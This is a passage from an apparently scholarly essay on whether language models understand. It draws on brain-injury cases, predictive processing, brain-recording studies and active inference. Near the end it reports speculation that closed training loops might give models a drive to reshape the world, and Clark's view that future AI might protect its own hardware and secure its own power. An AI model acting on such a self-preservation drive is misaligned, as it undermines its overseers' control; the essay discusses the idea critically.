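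If that theory is right, the patients still have something like wants, and a question may prompt them to act on those wants. A patient who answers may also be trying to help. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related condition, adynamia, who often talk about their plans and goals but can't get started on them, so they clearly have motives. Auto-activation deficit is therefore good evidence that understanding doesn't require initiative, but only weak evidence that it doesn't require motives.

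### Four replies

Someone who thinks that understanding requires these capacities can accept all of these results and still make at least four replies.

| Reply | Cases that answer it | Cases that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patients learned their concepts before the damage | People with amnesia from infancy; people with lifelong aphantasia | K.C., M.L., MX and adults with auto-activation deficit |
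| Some of the capacity remains | K.C. for episodic memory; MX for rotating mental pictures | Jon, H.C. and people with auto-activation deficit |
| Each person lacks one capacity, but a model may lack several | K.C., in part | Most of the others |
| They all have bodies and perception | None | All |

**Earlier learning.** In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared six children injured before their first birthday with five injured between the ages of 6 and 14. The older group had already learned to talk and knew a great deal about the world before their injuries, so only the younger group can answer the objection that the patients acquired their concepts before the damage. The younger group, along with Jon and H.C., shows that people can acquire ordinary concepts with severely impaired episodic memory. People with lifelong aphantasia show that this is also possible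 with severely impaired imagery.

There is no similar case involving motivation. The adults with auto-activation deficit had spent years wanting things, and those wants would have influenced what they paid attention to and learned. A child who had never wanted anything might not have learned to talk. These cases may show that people can use their understanding without initiative, but they can't show whether people need motives to acquire it.

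Jon can still recall a few events from his life, and his hippocampus is more active when he does so than when he merely knows that something happened. *Shaping the Space* makes a similar point about imagination, noting that Jon and P01, the two amnesic patients who could construct scenes, each kept about half of their hippocampal tissue. Duff and colleagues note that losing 40% of the volume may mean losing nearly all of the neurons, but some working neurons must survive if the remaining tissue still responds.

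K.C. is a better answer to this reply because he had almost no hippocampus left and could not re-experience any event. But he had learned his concepts before his accident, so no single patient rules out the possibility that children need a little episodic memory to acquire concepts and adults need none to use them. That requirement would be much weaker than the original. The 18 patients with developmental amnesia had far worse memory for events than almost anyone else, yet their general knowledge was close to normal. If so little episodic memory is enough, critics of language models need to explain what it contributes and show that models have nothing that could serve the same function.

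Studying people who lack one capacity at a time can't show whether a person could understand without several. Someone might use imagery to make up for missing episodic memory, or episodic memory to make up for missing imagery, but be unable to understand if they lacked both.

Some people lack more than one of these capacities, at least in part. K.C. could neither remember personal events nor imagine them. He also rarely started a conversation, though not because he had lost motivation. People with aphantasia often have poorer memory for personal events. But none of these people completely lacked all three of episodic memory, imagery and motives.

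The ways these people compensate weaken this reply but don't defeat it. When K.C. and H.C. worked out what strangers were thinking, they probably used general knowledge about people. People with aphantasia often say they solve problems in words. Language models have plenty of general knowledge and are good with words, so they may be able to use the same substitutes. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the sense of bodily movement that one person with aphantasia relied on. To defend the reply, a critic has to say which substitutes understanding requires and show that models lack all of them.

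**Bodies and perception.** None of these cases shows whether understanding requires a body. K.C. could see normally, and H.C. could look at her friends' faces when she couldn't imagine their thoughts. The people born blind whom Magnan and Kozlowski mention show only that people can understand space without vision, since they still have touch and movement. A proper test would require a person with no senses and no ability to move, but researchers couldn't ask that person what they understood.

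### Which requirements remain

People can have functional understanding without episodic memory. K.C. could use language and general knowledge without re-experiencing the past, and H.C. developed an ordinary ability to work out what strangers think and feel. People may still need episodic memory to understand friends and family in detail. Functional understanding does not require deliberate mental pictures either, even when it concerns how shapes fit together and turn. It also does not require the ability to start thinking without a prompt.

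The evidence on explanatory understanding is less direct, because most of the tests measured what people knew or could work out. But H.C. had to explain why remarks were tactless, and patients with damage to the hippocampus can work out how a plane crash might have been avoided. These results count against the idea that explanatory understanding requires remembering events or imagining coherent scenes. It does require counterfactual reasoning by definition, and the results are consistent with that because the patients could still reason this way.

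Representational understanding is harder to assess, because these experiments tested what people could do and did not examine how their brains represented a glass or a belief. To predict where Anna will look for the glass, a patient presumably has to represent both where it is and where she thinks it is. If so, neither representation depends on reliving the past.

K.C. seems to have kept experiential understanding, the conscious experience of meaning. Nobody suggests that he heard sentences as meaningless noise. According to Tulving, he had lost the awareness of reliving his own past but kept the awareness involved in knowing a fact. Experiential understanding therefore does not seem to require episodic memory. His case leaves open whether it requires motives, a body or a living brain, because he had all of them.

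## The argument that human brains are prediction machines too

Critics often call a language model "just" a next-token predictor, implying that predicting text is different in kind from thinking. A common reply, which draws on a neuroscience theory called predictive processing or predictive coding, is that the human brain is a prediction machine too. If so, people and models differ less than the argument from difference assumes, even if they differ in memory, imagination and agency.

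### How predictive processing works

According to predictive processing, the brain already has a model of the world and uses signals from the eyes and ears to correct it, rather than assembling a picture from those signals alone. The model has layers, and each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. For language, *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* places sounds at the bottom, meaning at the top, and syllables, words and phrases in between.

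Suppose someone says "she poured the water into a". The layer for meaning predicts a container, the layer for words predicts "glass", and the layer for sounds predicts a "g". If the next sound is "g", there is little to correct. If it is "b", the difference between the predicted and actual sound, called the prediction error, passes upward, and the higher layers update their prediction to "bowl" or "bucket".

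Prediction errors count in proportion to their reliability. An unexpected sound should change a listener's mind less at a noisy party than in a quiet room. Researchers measure reliability as the inverse of variance, so a source with half the variance is twice as reliable.

Suppose you reach for a glass in a dim room. You remember it being 20 centimetres from the edge of the table, with a variance of 4. A glimpse suggests 26 centimetres, with a variance of 2. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

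new estimate = prediction + (prediction variance / total variance) × error

= 20 + (4 / 6) × (26 − 20) = 24

The glimpse is twice as reliable as the memory, so the estimate moves two-thirds of the way towards it. In worse light, the glimpse might have a variance of 12, and the estimate would move only a quarter of the way, to 21.5. Over time, the brain also learns from its errors by changing the connections between neurons, which improves its later predictions.

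### Prediction error and training loss

A language model's training loss, −ln P, also measures how badly a prediction fitted what came next, and the two measures are closely related. If a prediction is a bell curve with its centre at μ and a variance of σ², then

−ln P(x) = (x − μ)² / 2σ² + a term that doesn't depend on x

where x is what actually arrives. The first part is the squared prediction error divided by twice the variance, so an error costs more when the prediction was confident. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing prediction errors, with the more reliable ones counting for more. The brain, like the model, needs no labelled data.

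Prediction errors have different effects in brains and language models. In the example of the glass, the error changes the brain's estimate within a fraction of a second, and according to the theory such corrections happen constantly. A language model's loss changes its weights, and only during training. In ordinary use, nothing compares the model's prediction with the next word the user types. The word enters the context window and affects later computations.

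The layers of a standard language model don't predict one another either. Information passes from the first layer to the last, and the loss depends only on the final output. A language model therefore learns from prediction errors, as the brain does on this theory, but it doesn't use them to process each new input.

### Scott Alexander's argument from levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that developers also train models in other ways, such as with human feedback. Commenters replied that this only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander accepts that description of the training and disputes what follows from it:

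1. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce. It couldn't fit everything a person needs to know into the genome, so it gave the brain ways to learn from experience.
2. The most powerful of these is predicting the next sensory input and changing the brain's connections when the prediction is wrong.
3. AI companies play the part of evolution. They couldn't write down everything a model needs to know, so they gave it ways to learn, of which the most powerful is next-token prediction.
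4. What a process selects for is not what the resulting system thinks about. People doing arithmetic aren't thinking about sex or survival, or predicting what a teacher will say next.
5. Prediction training has likewise built mechanisms inside models that don't resemble looking up which token usually follows which.
6. So being a next-token predictor no more rules out thought in a model than being a product of evolution, or a predictor of sensory input, rules it out in a person.

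A monk who takes a vow of celibacy illustrates the fourth step, because he decides with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Alexander admits that comparing reproduction with next-token prediction mixes up two levels. Reproduction corresponds more closely to the company's profit, and next-token prediction to predicting sensory input.

The argument refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict can't think. That claim depends on the assumption that a system can do only what its training rewarded. Human evolution is a counterexample, because it selected for reproduction and produced brains that can do algebra. This part of the argument would hold even if neuroscientists abandoned the theory of predictive processing.

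However, the argument doesn't show that models think as people do, or that they think at all. Knowing which process shaped a system tells us little about what is inside it. Evolution produced oysters and oak trees as well as people who can do algebra, and prediction training can produce both Claude and the word suggestions on a phone. Alexander goes further and writes that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". That claim needs separate evidence, because accurate predictions can come from something much less coherent, as with the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without a consistent law of gravity.

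### How Claude decides where to end a line

For the fifth step, Alexander relies on *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many training texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths.

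In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42: "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the total to 51 with its space, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the total to 46.

The model reaches its answer in three stages:

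1. **Counting the characters so far.** Early attention heads make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break and an average length of about four characters per token. They then correct it for unusually long or short tokens.
2. **Estimating the space left.** The model measures earlier lines in a similar way. Other attention heads then compare the current count with the line width, and respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. The model needs several of these heads, because one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.
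3. **Checking whether the next word fits.** The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A simple boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one place where a line should break and one where it shouldn't, the researchers' version of this boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations. Using a separate dimension for each of 150 possible counts would be wasteful, while a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart unless some activations were very large. The curve avoids both problems and lets the attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other.

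To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions from its activations. Its predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the count with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also created a kind of optical illusion for the model. Some of the attention heads that look for the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to code. Adding these characters to the example without changing the length of the line disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect.

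This is good evidence for the fifth step. A line break is a token, so deciding where to break a line is literally next-token prediction, yet the model does it by measuring and comparing lengths. But a word processor also counts characters to decide where to end a line, and nobody thinks it understands the text. The study shows that prediction training can produce a calculation that nobody programmed, but it doesn't show that such training produces human-like thought. The researchers also didn't study how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that take more than one token.

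Alexander compares the curve with doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of brain cells that track location. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar comparison with place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place, but they call such parallels suggestive and imperfect. They also produced curves with similar ripples in a simple simulation, just by packing many points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together. Brains and models may therefore form similar shapes because they face the same packing problem rather than because they think alike.

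### Predicting brain activity from language models

Brain recordings offer a more direct comparison. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. They used part of the data to fit a formula that predicted the brain's responses from a model's activations, then tested the formula on the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, they divided each score by a ceiling, the best score they estimated any model could achieve.

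The best model overall was a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It came close to 100% of the ceiling on two of the three sets of recordings and reached 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit the brain better (a correlation of 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

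Two other results in the paper make this less impressive. The ceilings for the two best-predicted sets were only 0.32 and 0.17, so even a score of 100% means a fairly weak correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. And the same GPT-2 model with random weights, without any training, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling.

Untrained models may fit brain recordings for a mundane reason. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues examined three widely used sets of recordings. Simple factors, such as a word's position and how quickly words arrived, fully accounted for the untrained models' success. These factors also fit the recordings about as well as trained models did.

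They also found a problem with how some researchers test their formulas. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later. If researchers assign moments to the training and test data at random, a formula can score well on the test because its training data included the moments on either side. According to *Open reviews* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the paper, this problem affects two of the core results from 2021.

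Even a sound correlation between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it fits brain recordings can be misleading. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) recorded the brain activity of five people listening to podcasts and compared the recordings with 97 representations, mostly taken from the layers of language models and translation systems. They checked which abilities went with a good fit to the recordings.

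| What the representation helps to predict | Correlation with brain fit |
| --- | --- |
| The next word | 0.847 |
| Other representations of language in general | 0.864 |
| The internal states of an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

A representation may fit the brain well when it contains many kinds of information about language, which are useful for prediction, translation and much else. This explains the correlations better than the idea that the brain's purpose is to predict words. If the first correlation showed that, the third should show that the brain's purpose is to translate English into German, yet none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

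Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a small version of GPT-2. The last of its 12 layers predicts the next word best, but the ninth fitted brain activity better, and adding the last layer to the ninth explained no more of that activity. They take this as a reason not to count a good fit as evidence for predictive processing, but not as evidence against it.

### Brain signals before a word begins

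Brain activity that contains information about a word before the person hears it would be stronger evidence of prediction. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for such activity in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They used electrodes to record brain activity in nine people with epilepsy who were listening to a 30-minute podcast.

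Another 50 people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words before seeing it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 mostly gave high probabilities to the words that people found easy to guess (a correlation of 0.79). For example, when a man in the story threw down cookies to attract some animals, both people and GPT-2 expected the word "monkeys".

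Goldstein and colleagues could use a word's embedding to predict some of the patients' brain activity from as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, activity before the word began matched the guess, and activity afterward matched the word the patients heard. Activity was also higher about 400 milliseconds after surprising words. The researchers concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word and registers an error when the prediction is wrong.

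However, neighbouring words are related. Someone who knows that a word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous one was "Sherlock", so the embedding of "Holmes" may help to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could explain the result by replacing the brain activity with the sound of the recording, which can't predict anything. A word's embedding still predicted the sound before the word began, and did so better for predictable words. The effect remained after the usual corrections for links between neighbouring words.

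This also weakens the finding about wrong guesses. GPT-2 bases its guesses on the preceding words, so even a wrong guess may be related to them.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested the more specific claim that the brain prepares for a word such as "glass" by activating its representation of the word early. If so, activity just before the word should resemble activity just after it. They used the same podcast recordings and magnetic recordings of people listening to about 10 hours of stories. Both sets of recordings showed the signal before each word. But a formula based on activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began worked only briefly before the word, and even that overlap disappeared when they removed what the earlier and later activity had in common. The rest of the early signal remained, so it can't have been an early copy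 of the brain's usual response to the word.

A listener could still expect something less specific, such as some kind of container. Testing that would take more than correlations, and in a 2026 commentary, *Language Models*, Antonello calls for experiments that intervene in the process. Researchers could change the character count inside Claude and see how that affected its output, but none of these brain studies changed what a listener expected and measured the result.

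### Why better predictors are worse models of readers

Reading times provide evidence that doesn't depend on brain recordings. People read predictable words faster, so if a model predicts words as people do, its probabilities should predict where readers slow down. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched reading times better. Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reading times of 180 people, with a correlation of 0.67 between how well a model predicted the next word and how well its activations matched those times.

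From about 2022, the relationship between a model's accuracy and its match to human reading reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show that the match improves with accuracy up to a point and then gets worse. The pattern appears both when readers press a key to reveal each word and when researchers track their eye movements.

They argue that the newer models predict words too well. Take the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A model that knows this fact might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.8, while a reader who doesn't know it might give it 0.01. With these made-up figures, the surprise, −ln P, is about 0.2 for the model and 4.6 for the reader. The model's surprise would therefore wrongly predict that "Tupelo" barely slows the reader down.

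Language models contain so much information partly because they are trained on far more text than a person could read. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also retain more of the text they process, and they can use earlier words in a text that a human reader would have forgotten.

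Several results support this explanation. Newer models, especially large ones, predict proper names like "Tupelo" much better than readers do. Models trained on less text match reading times better. Some training on biology or physics textbooks improves predictions of how experts in those subjects read, but too much makes the predictions worse. Limiting a model's access to earlier words can also improve its match to reading times.

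Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary. Most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts, in experiments that didn't control what readers knew or remembered. They recommend measuring each reader's knowledge of the facts in a text as well as reading times.

The reversal means that a model can get better at next-word prediction without becoming more like a person. People may still predict words, but a human reader and a language model can do so using very different knowledge and memory, and so expect different things.

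### How much of predictive processing neuroscientists accept

Few researchers doubt that people anticipate language. People read expected words faster, and in conversation they often start speaking so soon after the other person finishes that they must have anticipated the end of the sentence. Researchers disagree about the form this takes. Some think the brain activates the sound or meaning of a word in advance, while others think an expected word is just easier to fit into the context once it arrives.

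The larger claim, that layers of the brain constantly send each other predictions and errors (predictive coding), is more controversial. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, describes the brain's language areas as a hierarchy that works this way. Antonello and Huth find the theory plausible but hard to test, because other theories can explain most of the same results. They would consider it strong evidence if researchers found a brain circuit that learns language by predicting it. But they don't see what result could disprove the theory if "prediction" can also mean a vague expectation about the topic.

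The example of the glass shows why behaviour alone can't settle the question. A brain could reach the same estimate without calculating any error, by averaging the memory and the glimpse in proportion to their reliability:

(20/4 + 26/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 18 / 0.75 = 24

Someone who reaches 24 centimetres across the table has combined the two sources well, but nobody can tell from the reach whether their brain used a prediction error.

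"The brain is a prediction machine too" could mean that the brain makes many predictions. That is well supported, but it does little to show that brains and language models are alike, since a computer that forecasts the weather also makes many predictions. The claim could also mean that prediction is the main principle by which the brain works. That would be a much more important similarity, but neuroscientists have not established it.

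## Whether predicting text differs from the prediction a living body does

Even if the brain works mainly by prediction, it might predict in a very different way from a language model. A language model predicts text, whereas an animal has to predict what will happen to its own body and may die if it gets this wrong.

Researchers who use active inference, a theory that extends predictive processing from perception to action, disagree about how much this difference matters. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the theory, and four colleagues, including the philosopher Andy Clark, argued that generative AI misses something essential to understanding because it learns passively. Jan Kulveit and two colleagues replied that the difference is mostly one of degree and might largely disappear.

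### Two ways to reduce an error

According to active inference, organisms reduce prediction errors both by changing their beliefs and by changing the world. If you expect to see a glass on the table and there isn't one, you can decide that you were wrong, or you can put a glass there.

Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024), in *Active inference goes to school*, illustrate this with body temperature. A living human is nearly always at about 37°C, so the theory treats 37°C as the temperature the body "expects". This expectation is essentially built in and need not be conscious. If the body cools, lowering the expectation would remove the error but leave the person in danger. Instead, the body shivers, and the person may ask for a blanket.

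A simplified formula shows why the organism acts:

cost = (s − μ)² / 2σₛ² + (μ − 37)² / 2σₚ²

Here s is the sensed temperature and μ is the brain's estimate of the true temperature. The first term measures how badly the estimate fits s, and the second how far it is from 37. The two variances, σₛ² and σₚ², measure how unreliable the senses are and how loose the expectation of 37 is. The whole expression is a simple case of what Friston calls free energy, which organisms minimise on this theory. Perception lowers it by changing μ, and action by changing s.

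Suppose the sensory reading is 36°C with a variance of 0.09. If the brain's estimate stays at 37°C, the error term is about 5.6. The table shows how far the brain can reduce this term, again with made-up figures.

| Expectation of 37°C | Best estimate without acting | Cost without acting | Cost after warming up to 37°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose (variance 0.81) | 36.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tight (variance 0.01) | 36.9 | 5.0 | 0 |

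When the expectation is loose, a change of belief removes 90% of the penalty, so the organism has little reason to warm up. A tight expectation leaves 90% of the penalty in place until the body gets warmer. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* that predictions about vital quantities have to be very precise, because the body can survive only within narrow ranges.

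An expectation that resists the evidence in this way is much like a desire, as *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) acknowledges. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, compare the body with a temperature controller, whose setting we can also call a prediction. So acting to make a prediction come true doesn't by itself distinguish a living thing from a thermostat.

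Animals differ from a simple thermostat partly because they act in advance, which *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) calls allostasis. A person puts on a coat before going out into the snow, while their temperature is still normal. Acting in advance requires knowing about things like weather and coats, and sometimes about other people, who may help or harm them. Keeping a few internal quantities steady can therefore require a detailed model of the outside world.

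*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) contrasts prediction in living organisms with prediction in language models. A model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism's depend on both its history and the need to stay in states in which it can live.

### The argument of *Generating meaning*

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, which first appeared online in 2023, build an argument about understanding on this contrast. Clark and Friston are among the five authors. The argument runs:

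1. To stay alive, organisms must predict and control how their actions change what they sense.
2. To do this they intervene in the world, which constantly tests their models of it.
3. Such testing is "essential to the development of genuine understanding".
4. Generative AI learns its models passively, without testing them.
5. So passive AI does not develop genuine understanding.

The first premise is the least controversial. *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of a brain learning to expect that treading on a cat's tail will lead to wailing and perhaps a scratch. An animal couldn't choose between actions if it couldn't predict their results.

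Clark also uses the cat to explain the second premise. Seeing the cat is correlated with seeing the furniture in the flat, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause the wailing. Someone who only watches may confuse correlation with causation, but they could learn the difference by moving the furniture out and finding the cat still there.

Some evidence suggests that acting helps people understand. Di Paolo and colleagues describe research on three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects well or make sense of other people's reaching. After the infants picked up toys with Velcro mittens, they recognised the same action when an experimenter performed it. This supports a weaker version of the third premise, in which acting on the world is one good way to understand it.

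The third premise, the weakest part of the argument, needs more than that. Clark describes the text that models learn from as a "verbal fossil trail" of human action, and compares a model to someone who has the records of every past experiment but can't run a new one. That would limit what the person could learn, but they would still know a great deal about causes, because the records describe what people changed and what happened next. Astronomers understand why stars shine without being able to alter one, although they learned about heat and light from things they could handle. So understanding may require testing without requiring each learner to do the tests.

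Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, consider the objection that a large and varied enough dataset would make agency unnecessary, because it would cover every relevant case. They doubt this, partly because a system that learns only from human data can't go beyond what humans know and express. That suggests a limit on what the system can discover, but it doesn't show that the system fails to understand what is already in the data.

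Clark also defends the third premise by arguing that intervening anchors knowledge to the world it describes. Without this anchor, a model might learn how "cat", "tail" and "scratch" are related, yet its words might not be about cats. The dispute about the octopus raises the same issue, and the replies based on the structure of text and on borrowed reference apply here too.

### Computational and embodied readings

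How different a text predictor looks from a brain also depends on how one interprets predictive processing. Poth and colleagues describe a split between computational and embodied versions of the theory.

On the computational reading, associated with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, the brain is cut off from the world and has to infer what is out there from the signals it gets. The theory describes this separation with a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary around a system. Things outside affect the inside only through the senses, and the inside affects things outside only through action. If the brain is in this position, a language model is in a similar one but has worse evidence, because its signals are words, mostly from people's descriptions of the world.

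The embodied reading treats prediction as a means of control. Clark ties perception to what a body needs and can do, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it grows out of the more basic task of regulating the body. The brain then needs a model good enough to act on, which may leave out most of what is there. *A tale of two densities* argues that researchers have misrepresented active inference by conflating it with brain-centred theories. If the embodied reading is right, a text predictor does something like one part of what brains do, but without the purpose that part serves in them.

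Poth and colleagues defend a version of the embodied reading, in which biological intelligence is the use of accurate prediction for control. One of their examples is a tick on a plant, which lets go when it detects butyric acid, a chemical mammals give off. The tick needs only a rough prediction that an animal is below, but if it misses, it has to spend energy climbing back up. Its surroundings and energy budget therefore determine how accurate its predictions need to be, whereas for a language model the training data determines this.

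They also argue that organisms are better at what they call re-concretisation, or filling in a general pattern with the details of a new situation. New Caledonian crows have bent wire into a hook to get at food. A ballet dancer can learn salsa quickly by drawing on a trained sense of balance and timing, while a language model can describe the steps but has no feeling for momentum or a partner's lead.

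The dancer example shows that text doesn't give a model a bodily skill, but many people understand how a dance works without being able to do it. Poth and colleagues offer the ARC puzzles as a test that doesn't involve moving a body, and argue that models need representative examples to solve such puzzles reliably. That claim is hard to maintain now that leading models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The argument from control explains well why brains predict, but, as with Alexander's comparison with evolution, the purpose that produced a predictor doesn't determine what it can learn.

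### Language models with a gap in the loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) replies directly to *Generating meaning*. It argues that language models are unusual active inference systems that already have most of the parts such a system needs. A language model has an internal model that can generate its own inputs, and training adjusts it to reduce prediction error. On this view, the training text serves as sensory input.

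This input is very strange compared with a person's. They ask the reader to imagine hearing nothing but other people's conversations, which switch every few minutes to a different year, place and set of speakers. Someone says that a woman drew her sword and shouted "Heretics must die!" This could be history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a listener predicting the next sentence has to keep all three possibilities in mind. A person with only such input might find invented worlds as real as the actual one. On this account, some of a model's false statements are to be expected, because the model isn't anchored to one time and place.

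Kulveit and colleagues deny that language models can't act. A model's output changes the world when someone follows its advice, publishes its text or connects it to other software. What the models of 2023 mostly lacked was a way to perceive the results. Developers trained a new model about once a year, and little of what the previous one had done in use found its way back into training. They described three ways this might change, in order of how tight the loop would be:

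- A model's published output ends up in the training data of its successor.
- Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
- The model learns continuously, with its own outputs and users' responses changing its weights as it works.

They expected developers to close the gap because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently. They also predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves. A person watching dozens of security cameras could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens is them, and a model might likewise learn about itself by seeing what its actions do.

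Their boldest prediction was that closing the loop would give models a drive to change the world to fit their predictions. The mechanism they describe could produce something like this. If a model popularises a phrase, the phrase appears in new text, and a successor with the same habits will predict that text well. Shivering is different because it pulls the body's temperature towards a fixed expectation of 37°C. A text predictor's expectations depend on its training text, and none of them has to stay fixed for the model to go on existing. A closed loop might make the world's text more predictable, but that alone wouldn't give a model anything like a survival instinct.

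### How much of the loop had closed by 2026

The gap is much smaller than in 2023, though not quite in the way Kulveit and colleagues described.

| Part of the loop | Organism | Chat model of 2023 | Agent of late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on its surroundings | Constantly | Mostly through its users | Through tools |
| Observes the results | Usually at once | Rarely | During the task |
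| Learns lastingly from the results | Throughout life | Only if developers train on them | Mostly in training |
| Chooses what to explore | Yes | No | Within a task |
| Must act to go on existing | Yes | No | No |

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that prints the wrong date. It suspects the function that handles time zones and changes it. When it runs the program, the date is still wrong, so it concludes that the cause is elsewhere. The agent has intervened, observed the effect and corrected its account of what causes what, which is the kind of test *Generating meaning* described. An agent that runs for hours may do this hundreds of times. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) likewise describes agents with memory and tools that check their understanding of a task against an external world.

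The argument's fourth premise, that generative AI doesn't test its models, is therefore no longer true of such agents. In reinforcement learning, the results also change the model's weights. Developers such as the K2 Team also pretrain models on synthetic text, though that text doesn't have to come from an earlier version of the same model. The models still don't learn continuously in ordinary use, which would be the tightest of the three loops.

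Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, acknowledge that an interactive stage can now follow passive training, but point out that this stage is typically much shorter and that current systems lack truly continual learning and intrinsic motivation. They also object that developers often start with language and then attach vision and action to it, whereas humans build a model of the world by acting in it and then attach language to that model. The neuroscience they review is good evidence that animals build their models through action, but it does not show whether a system that starts with language can reach the same result.

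Living bodies and language models also differ in what drives their learning. In active inference, one quantity governs both belief and action. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher score, which isn't the same as making its predictions come true. If an agent expects a test to pass and it fails, the surprise alone doesn't change the agent's weights. One could describe the score as an "expectation" of success, but the developers would still have chosen it.

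It is unclear how much a closed loop between action and perception matters, because a system can have one and understand very little. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Pengi, a 1987 program that behaved competently by linking perception closely to action, without an explicit internal model of the world. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and according to Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, most of their activity reflects a largely built-in system for sequencing movements. The worm acts, senses the results and can die, but its model mainly concerns its own movements.

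### No body to keep alive

The last row of the table has not changed since 2023. Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment (interacting with the world) from internal embodiment (monitoring and regulating one's own internal state). They write that work on models combining language with images and other inputs has dealt almost entirely with the external kind. A robot that can open a cabinet has external embodiment, but the language model controlling it may have no equivalent of hunger.

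One proposal is to give models internal states to regulate, such as a simulated energy level. Researchers disagree about whether that would put anything at stake for the model. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) argues that the aim of minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a standard of its own, so that its surroundings would mean something to it and not just to its users. But it considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, and that real autonomy needs a material body. *Small steps for mankind* holds that simulated agents without physical bodies can count as embodied if they meet certain formal conditions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds instead that the mathematics of active inference becomes meaningful only once a living organisation that maintains itself already exists.

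The objection has some force. When a simulated agent's energy reaches zero, it stops because a programmer wrote a rule to stop it, and changing one line would let it carry on. A robot with a flat battery stops regardless of its program, but it stays intact until someone recharges it. An animal has to keep feeding and repairing itself to continue existing. A language model's weights can sit on a disk for years without the model doing anything to preserve them, and developers can copy them as often as they like.

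Clark concludes that it isn't "obviously off-limits" for future AI systems to protect their own hardware and secure their own power, though nothing in their situation in 2024 pushed them to do so. Di Paolo and colleagues, including Clark, take no position on whether language models are cognitive systems, but they doubt that the models available when they wrote truly understood.

### What having something at stake might add

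A stake might be necessary for understanding, for caring or for consciousness, and the case is different for each.

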